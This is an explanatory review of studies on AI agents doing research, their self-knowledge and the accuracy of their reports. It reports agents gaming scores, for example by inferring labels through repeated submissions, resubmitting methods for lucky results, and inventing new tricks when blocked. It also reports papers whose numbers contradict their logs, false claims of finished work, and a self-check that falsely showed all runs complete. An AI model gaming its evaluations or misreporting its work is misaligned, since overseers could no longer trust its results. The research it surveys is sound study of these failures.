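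The experiment also had no human researcher working to the same six-day limit. A person might well have failed too, since the original authors took months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budget unused and the graders mainly objected to how the agents chose and interpreted their experiments. Some faults, such as the excessive length, don't depend on the graders' taste. The study is good evidence that these agents handled these two projects badly, but it doesn't show how often agents fail at open-ended research.

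### Nine agents and one score

Agents have done much better on research problems with a numerical score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Some labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the stronger model to do as well as it would with correct labels. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

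Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (accuracy of the stronger model − accuracy of its weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the stronger model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the stronger model reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75.

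Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could share findings on a forum and invent new methods, so the comparison shows what the whole system achieved, not how one agent compares with one person.

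The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by luck. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones when these were blocked. A high score in this set-up is therefore not enough to show that a method works.

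In tests on other data, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from random variation. They suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough, so it may still work on larger models.

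In early trials, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents that started from a vague direction and formed their ideas as they worked. Many of the prewritten ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents that committed to them wasted computing time.

### The same model with fixed tests

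Claude Opus 4.8, which did badly in the shadow evaluations, did far better in a follow-up to Anthropic's project. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in small language models. Existing benchmarks measured each behaviour. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program then scored the resulting model. The agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

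The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues took more care than the earlier project to keep the agents from gaming the scores. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities and checked the leading methods on a hidden test, where the top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model. A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

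Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. For three of the behaviours, no human idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities. Evidently, people's untested proposals often fail too.

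The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas to begin with. When new agents started from the human ideas, they did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point.

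### Testing hundreds of ideas automatically

Carrying out research ideas can also be automated. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes ideas and writes the code for them, and a cluster of machines runs the experiments. They applied it to two problems with clear scores: improving a small language model's mathematical accuracy through further training, and training a different small model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible.

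| | Starting method | Best method found by AI | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford graduate course, and the human result for training time came from a public competition. The AI system's 0.6-point lead in mathematics means little, because the system chose its winner from hundreds of candidates using the same score that the table reports. Its gain over the starting method is much too large for this selection to explain. On training time, it remained far behind the best human entry.

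Most of the individual ideas were poor. In mathematics, the ideas that ran averaged about 44% to 48% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of idea, which is no better than the starting method. One sensible-sounding plan was to identify the words that contributed most to a correct answer and strengthen the model's learning from them, but it lowered accuracy to 45.2%. The search succeeded because it tested hundreds of ideas, kept those that worked and used them to generate more.

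A failed run did not always mean that the idea was bad. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas about mathematics, 84% ran and produced a result when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code. Automatic execution therefore tests both the idea and the model's coding, and may discard good ideas that are hard to program.

Si and colleagues also tried to improve a model's ideas by rewarding it for good results. Its average score rose, but its best ideas did not improve. On the training-time problem, the same two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model had learned to propose changes that were easy to carry out, which made its proposals more dependable.

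### Laboratory tests

In biology and medicine, people usually still carry out the experiments. Google's AI co-scientist, built on its Gemini models, generates hypotheses, has them compete in simulated debates and revises the winners. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report three biomedical applications, all involving human experts. In one, the system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some killed cancer cells in laboratory tests. According to Nature Asia's press release, the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

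These tests show a lot that ratings of the hypotheses could not. In eleven comparisons, experts ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, but only slightly better than the 2.5 that a random order would give.

The second application concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system which proteins that regulate gene activity might be worth targeting with drugs. It suggested three, and one of the scientists chose two others from the literature for comparison. The team tested drugs against all five on miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the system's three targets blocked the scarring without harming the cells, while those against the third were toxic and did not work. Drugs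 against the scientist's two targets did not reduce the scarring.

The successful drugs are a real result, and one of them, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. But the comparison with the scientist is too small to show that the system chose better targets. If chance alone determined which two of the five targets worked, both would be on the system's list 30% of the time. Also, many drugs for liver fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

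The third application resembled a shadow evaluation. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and they asked the system to explain it. The system proposed the same mechanism, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts. This is impressive evidence that the system can form a correct hypothesis, but not that it could have done the experiments, which the researchers had already completed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also proposed directions close to those of the experts, but the agents' projects later failed.

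### What the successful cases had in common

A fixed measure of success seems to be the most important difference. It allows a system to produce many poor ideas and still succeed, as long as a test can pick out the good ones. If each idea has a probability p of working, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each idea has a 2% chance of success, a single proposal will almost certainly fail, but 150 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. Real ideas are less independent because models tend to repeat themselves. Even so, proposals that are disappointing individually, as in the 2025 execution study, can be useful to a system that tests hundreds. The same applies to mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

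People chose the problem and the tests in Anthropic's two projects, but in the shadow evaluations the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. A detector of shifted data can also be scored, but only after someone has chosen realistic data and fair comparisons, which the agents did badly. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck once agents can propose and carry out ideas themselves.

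The successful projects also differed in other ways. Their experiments were short, so an agent learned within hours or less whether an idea had worked and could easily drop it if it hadn't. Several agents shared their results, and in Chen and colleagues' project each attempt began with a fresh session and a record of earlier scores, which may have prevented the kind of drift seen in the six-day runs. The standards were different too, since a method can score very well and still make a paper that experts would reject as unoriginal or badly explained. Nobody has yet separated these factors by giving the same agents the same problem with and without a fixed measure.

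The evidence on newer models also comes mainly from scored tasks. According to Build Fast with AI (2026), the company Prime Intellect had 18 models try to speed up the training of a small language model, in a total of 153 runs. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap that the test measured, and Claude Opus 5 closed 52% to 54%. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 as a research agent in their first shadow evaluations because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they write that they plan to test Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of unpublished papers and to repeat the evaluations regularly.

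## Do AI systems know what they can do?

Most projects are too slow or expensive to attempt hundreds of times, so people have to decide in advance which ones to give to an AI system. The simplest method is to ask the system whether it will succeed. Its answer is useful only if the system has some information about its own abilities.

### Where self-knowledge could come from

A model's training text ends before the model exists, so the benchmark scores and complaints about mistakes in it are about earlier models. A model that relied on this text to judge its abilities would in effect be describing its predecessors, and would tend to rate itself too low if it was much better than they were.

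Post-training also shapes how a model describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because its developers trained it to do so. The model did not have to inspect itself to give that description. Developers could also train a model to sound modest or confident, whatever its abilities.

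During a task, an agent gathers evidence about what it can do, such as error messages and failed tests. A record of its earlier successes and failures would be evidence too. Anyone who reads the same logs can use this evidence, so the agent has no special advantage in judging its own abilities.

Finally, a model might draw on its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. These could indicate, for instance, whether it is recalling a fact or guessing. Philosophers call such inward observation introspection, and they say someone has privileged access when introspection provides information that an outside observer cannot get in the same way. If AI systems had privileged access to their own abilities, evaluators could learn things from their self-assessments that outside tests might miss.

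### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about answers they would give, such as whether the next number they gave in a series would be odd or even, or what the second letter of their answer to another question would be. The model had to reply at once, without first writing out the answer. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of questions about the first model.

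Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. For GPT-4o's behaviour, the figures were 49.4% for GPT-4o itself and 36.6% for Llama. General ability cannot explain both results, since GPT-4o is the stronger model overall. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

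Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves: they internally compute what they would answer, then extract the requested property, such as the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common name. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. A research project involves far more steps than a story, so self-simulation is unlikely to reveal whether a model could complete the project.

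Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) came to a more negative conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They studied 21 openly available models without any special training. They gave each model pairs of slightly different sentences and compared the probabilities it assigned to them with its answer when asked which was better English. Most models did well by both methods, but a model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities. Its answers agreed about as well with the probabilities of a closely related model, such as a copy trained from different random starting numbers.

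Song and colleagues therefore argue that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. Binder and colleagues compared models from different families with different training data, so their results are open to this objection. One of their experiments is less exposed to it. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they changed its behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The two studies agree about models that have not been trained to predict themselves. Before that training, Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves about as poorly as always guessing the most common answer would.

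A model can also give a plausible account of its internal state by reading its own output. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. After writing a "crazy" sentence on request, the models nearly always answered high, and after a factual sentence they nearly always answered low, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about one another's. A model that judged its research ability by how competent its proposal sounded would be making a similar mistake.

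### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing a model's activations. To represent a concept such as capital letters, he took the difference between the model's activations on text in capitals and on ordinary text. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added this difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In these cases the model reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

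Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's earlier output, and the model must internally represent the state as its own before reporting it. His experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and adds that other details in the models' reports may be invented.

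Later experiments also found that some models respond to injected concepts, but researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most responsive layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and in none of the 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to tell what. Some of its positive answers were also spurious. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

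Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "manipulation of the text" was an available answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. They may therefore have been reacting to anything odd in the text or in their activations. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

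*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is more favourable. It traces the detection of injected concepts to specific parts of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, and finds that the ability appears only after post-training. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more than their ordinary answers show. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looks for weak signals of detection in Qwen-32B's output probabilities, but finds that detection depends strongly on the wording of the prompt.

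Even if this ability is real, it is very different from knowing whether one can finish a project. A person can notice a sudden odd thought without knowing how long it would take them to write a book.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

Some experiments test more directly whether a model can predict when it will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer a set of exam questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B did about equally well, at 78.2%. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged even Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

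A record of past results helped a model judge answers more than being the model that wrote them. Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the successes and failures of eight models, and it judged answers more accurately than Llama 3 70B did using its own confidence. Human forecasters also improve by keeping track of their past predictions, but a language model normally starts each conversation without such a record.

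Privileged access may be hard to detect because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so signs that a second model will succeed also predict the first one's success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. They trained simple programs to predict success from the models' activations, rather than asking the models for forecasts. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than another model's did, but in mathematics they had no advantage.

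This difference makes sense if models vary in which facts they remember, while any competent reader can judge how hard a mathematics problem is. Planning a research project is probably more like solving a mathematics problem than recalling a fact. If so, an outsider with a good record of the system's past projects may be able to predict its success as well as the system can. The experiments used fairly small models, and information in a model's activations does not always show up in its answers.

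### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators can compare forecasts from any source with what happens. They need to measure both calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the results, and discrimination, which is how reliably tasks that succeed were given higher probabilities than tasks that fail.

Suppose that a model forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves four of them. Its average forecast is 80% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 40 points:

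overconfidence = average forecast − actual success rate

It also doesn't discriminate between successes and failures, because it gave every task the same forecast. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

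A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for every task always scores 0.25. The following table compares three invented models that each solve four of the ten tasks.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
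|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 40 points | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 95% for the four successes, 70% for the six failures | 40 points | 1 | 0.30 |
| 40% for every task | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The model in the second row is badly overconfident, but its forecasts are the most useful for choosing tasks. Someone with a record of its results would soon learn that it succeeds when it forecasts 95% and fails when it forecasts 70%, and could correct the overconfidence with simple arithmetic. The model in the third row has the best Brier score, but its forecasts can't help anyone decide which task to give it, because they don't separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, and no arithmetic can correct that.

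### Forecasts before coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

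Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable models from OpenAI and Meta did not make better forecasts than the same company's weaker models. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, but most Claude models still made this distinction less well than several models from other companies.

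Barkan and colleagues then made failure costly. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each of which it could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. They used 512 such series, with tasks chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its program had worked, and it could see this record when deciding on the next contract.

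If a model has a probability p of success, its expected profit from accepting a contract is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) × $1

A model's forecast of a 70% success rate implies average earnings of 40 cents per contract. If its true success rate is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could solve and average 50 cents per contract offered.

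The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts. They tended to accept contracts when they forecast a high chance of success and decline them when they forecast a low one, and they were somewhat risk-averse. This suggests that their stated probabilities reflected whatever guided their decisions. The decisions were poor mainly because the forecasts were too high.

Experience helped some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident and still earned roughly nothing. Even the models that improved did not get much better at telling which tasks they could solve. They earned more mostly because they began using the limited ability they already had to turn down the least promising tasks. All the models still forecast success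 rates above 50%, even though they had failed half the time.

The study had no human participants, but Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones at least about as well as people did. AI systems are therefore not necessarily more overconfident than people, though a person's past work is usually easier to check.

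### Forecasts about finished programs

A forecast might improve once there is a finished program to inspect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult tasks that required changes to existing software. One agent wrote a patch (a set of code changes), and another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read files but not run the program or its tests. Some of these agents gave their estimate before any work had begun, and others after seeing the finished patch.

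| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

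The agents were far too confident at every stage. They were also overconfident about patches from another company's model, so a bias toward their own work doesn't fully explain the overconfidence.

The agents that saw the patch were slightly worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones than those that had seen only the task and the existing code, probably because a patch can look sensible whether or not it works. An agent making its estimate before the work has to consider what makes the task difficult, while one that sees the patch can check whether the code is coherent, and most code written by these models is. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that made its estimate beforehand gave a 45% chance of success, because finding the exact name of a setting would be hard without outside documentation. The agent that saw the patch found its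 logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. AUROC dropped in all three models, but with only 100 tasks, none of the drops was statistically significant. Seeing the patch didn't make the agents more confident on average. Gemini's average forecast fell by 22 points and Claude's by 3, while GPT's rose by 3. If the patch misled the agents, it did so mainly by making them worse at telling good work from bad.

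### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told some agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one case, a patch was meant to make a library website return an additional book identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs followed the data further through the program, found that another step would still leave out the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

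The new instruction reduced average overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. But subtracting 14 points from every forecast would achieve about the same reduction without using any information about the patches. To test whether the instruction did more than lower every forecast, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the forecasts fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from lowering both groups about equally. A standard statistical correction of the original forecasts improved calibration much more than the search for bugs did. When forecasts barely distinguish working patches from failing ones, such a correction mostly moves them close to the average success rate, which makes them better calibrated but not much more informative.

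The other two models lowered their forecasts more for failing patches than for working ones, Gemini by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude by 16 compared with 8. A uniform drop across all patches can therefore explain about a third of Gemini's average reduction and somewhat more than half of Claude's. The rest may mean the models got better at telling failing patches from working ones, although neither model's difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per patch from 23 cents to 52, and all three models were still at least 20 points overconfident.

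### Confidence during a task

The two studies found opposite trends in confidence as the models worked. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models multi-step software tasks and asked for a new forecast after each tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and found that confidence usually fell. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. A system may therefore also understate its abilities, by mistake or on purpose.

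Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, which may have taken each completed step as progress. In the other study, a separate agent read an unfinished attempt, with instructions to consider signs of confusion. That study also used harder tasks and different models. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

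Whether confidence rises or falls during a task matters less than whether it separates successes from failures. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, average confidence in attempts that would succeed stayed within 5 points of average confidence in attempts that would fail. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the task. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models became better at discriminating as they worked.

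People who want to end failing projects early therefore can't rely on a drop in an agent's confidence as a signal, at least with most of these models. In Barkan and colleagues' study, models that reason at length before answering did no better than others.

### Terminal tasks and training on results

Newer models have replaced those in both studies. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested three recent open models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a computer, repair software or process data. Each model forecast its own success after seeing only the task description. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The other two models, both much smaller, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points.

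These figures make the stronger model look much more self-aware, but part of the difference comes from its higher success rate. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of tasks and the small model Qwen3.5-9B about 42%. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives average forecasts of roughly 86% and 80%. The two models therefore made similar predictions, and GLM-5.2's were more accurate mainly because it solved more tasks. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

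Overconfidence could therefore shrink as models improve, even if they learn nothing about their own abilities, and it could return on harder tasks. On the more difficult benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by 2 to 3 points less than their success rates fell.

Training on actual results may help more directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In two text-based games, agents with about 7 billion parameters learned to recognize early which tasks they would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. They did not clearly learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and results on a simulated shopping website were inconclusive. The method also needs many tasks with known outcomes, which few research projects provide.

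### Forecasts about research

The coding and terminal tasks in these studies have a clear test of success, and most are far shorter than a research project, so the results may not apply to research forecasts. Systems would plausibly be at least as overconfident about research, since the work is harder and feedback comes more slowly, but these results cannot show that.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a leading model's forecasts of whether it would solve open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Across 87 problems, the average forecast chance of success was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

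Solving nine conjectures is still impressive, and the forecasts were useful for predicting which ones would be solved. Their AUROC was 0.714, higher than that of any model in Kaddour and colleagues' main comparison.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved six of the 26 problems with a forecast of at least 70% (23%), but only three of the other 61 (5%). A mathematician who had time to try the model only on the first group would have found two thirds of the solutions with less than a third of the attempts.

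The model had given a forecast of at least 70% to six of the nine problems it solved and to 20 of the 78 it did not. High forecasts were therefore 2.6 times as common among the problems it solved, a likelihood ratio of (6/9) / (20/78). But the model solved only nine of the 87 problems overall, so even among those with a high forecast it solved just six of 26, or roughly one in four.

With only nine successes, a few different results could change these estimates a lot. The lowest forecast was also 50%, so the forecasts do not show how well the model recognizes problems it has almost no chance of solving. Mathematics may be an especially favourable case, because a proof either works or doesn't. To forecast success in an experimental project, a system would also have to predict how the data will turn out and whether the chosen test is fair.

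## Do AI agents report their own work accurately?

Anyone with access to an agent's files can check its report on finished work as soon as the report is written, whereas nobody can check a forecast until the work is done. Suppose an agent's paper reports 84.6% accuracy for a new memory design. The files could reveal any of four faults.

| Fault | What the files show |
|---|---|
| Invention | No run produced 84.6%. |
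| Misattribution | The old design scored 84.6%, and the new one scored 81.2%. |
| Selective reporting | The new design scored 84.6% in the best of ten runs, and the paper leaves out the other nine. |
| Omission | The new design scored 84.6%, but a missing file kept the agent from running half of the test, and the paper does not mention it. |

The files often do not show why a fault occurred. An agent may leave out nine runs to make its method look better or because it has lost track of them, and the paper would read the same either way.

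### Fifteen problems set by scientists

The most detailed evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), which presents a benchmark of 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. To create them, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, chose papers of their own and proposed follow-ups that nobody had published. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems have no single score to improve, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

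The scientists also said what a successful follow-up paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and detailed grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The questions cover three conditions. Integrity means the paper describes the work truthfully (for example, its numbers match the logs). Completeness means the agent has handed in everything the task required, and sufficiency means the results meet the scientist's standard. Lee and colleagues graded the conditions separately, so a paper that honestly described a failed experiment could still meet the integrity condition.

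Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent had the original paper, its code and data, web access and no time limit. It also knew the conditions in advance, including the rule that numbers must match the logs. When an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the paper complete. An AI judge running on GPT-6-Astra, the same model as one of the agents, graded the papers.

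### How strict the integrity rule is

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. On integrity, 114 failed, only one was complete, and none fully met a scientist's standard. In 128 cases, the agent had not supplied adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Such completeness failures are not necessarily signs of dishonesty.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% of the integrity items | Average share of integrity items met |
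|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper failed on integrity if it missed a single item. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, analysed the judge's published verdicts and counted 2,376 integrity items, or about 18 per paper. If an agent meets each item with probability q, independently of the others, then

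P(a paper meets all 18 items) = q¹⁸

For Claude Opus 5.5, with q = 0.904, this gives a pass rate of about 16%, compared with an actual 27%. For GPT-6-Astra, with q = 0.978, it gives about 67%, compared with an actual 73%. An agent that meets nine items in ten will therefore fail with most of its papers. The number of passes also depends on how an agent's errors are spread across its papers. GPT-5.6-Sol met slightly fewer items than Claude Opus 5.5 but passed with more papers, because its errors were concentrated in fewer of them.

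Six agents never passed under the strict rule, and none of their papers would have passed even if meeting 90% of the items had been enough. These agents met only 54% to 67% of the items on average.

It makes sense to be strict about integrity, because one false statement about the main result can make a paper worthless. But the items were not equally serious. A paper that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine failed just like one that described an experiment that never took place. The pass rate also depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, a different judge passed twice as many.

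No human researchers attempted the same problems, so the results do not show how many human papers would pass. Human papers contain many errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of them.

### What the papers got wrong

The most common fault, found in 90 of the 135 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and the agent's own code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work. Many papers had more than one of these faults. The agent wrote results directly into its code and presented them as computed in only two papers.

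In the examples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe as typical, the paper was close to what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 epochs of training (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Another said the training schedule was the same in every condition, but the schedules differed. A third described a physical model with a term that the final simulation did not use. About half of the papers claimed work that the agents had not done, but most of these seem to have described a real project inaccurately rather than invented one.

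Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the papers had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to start the experiments included only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check whether all the experiments had finished, but that program took its list of experiments from the first program instead of the plan. The check therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

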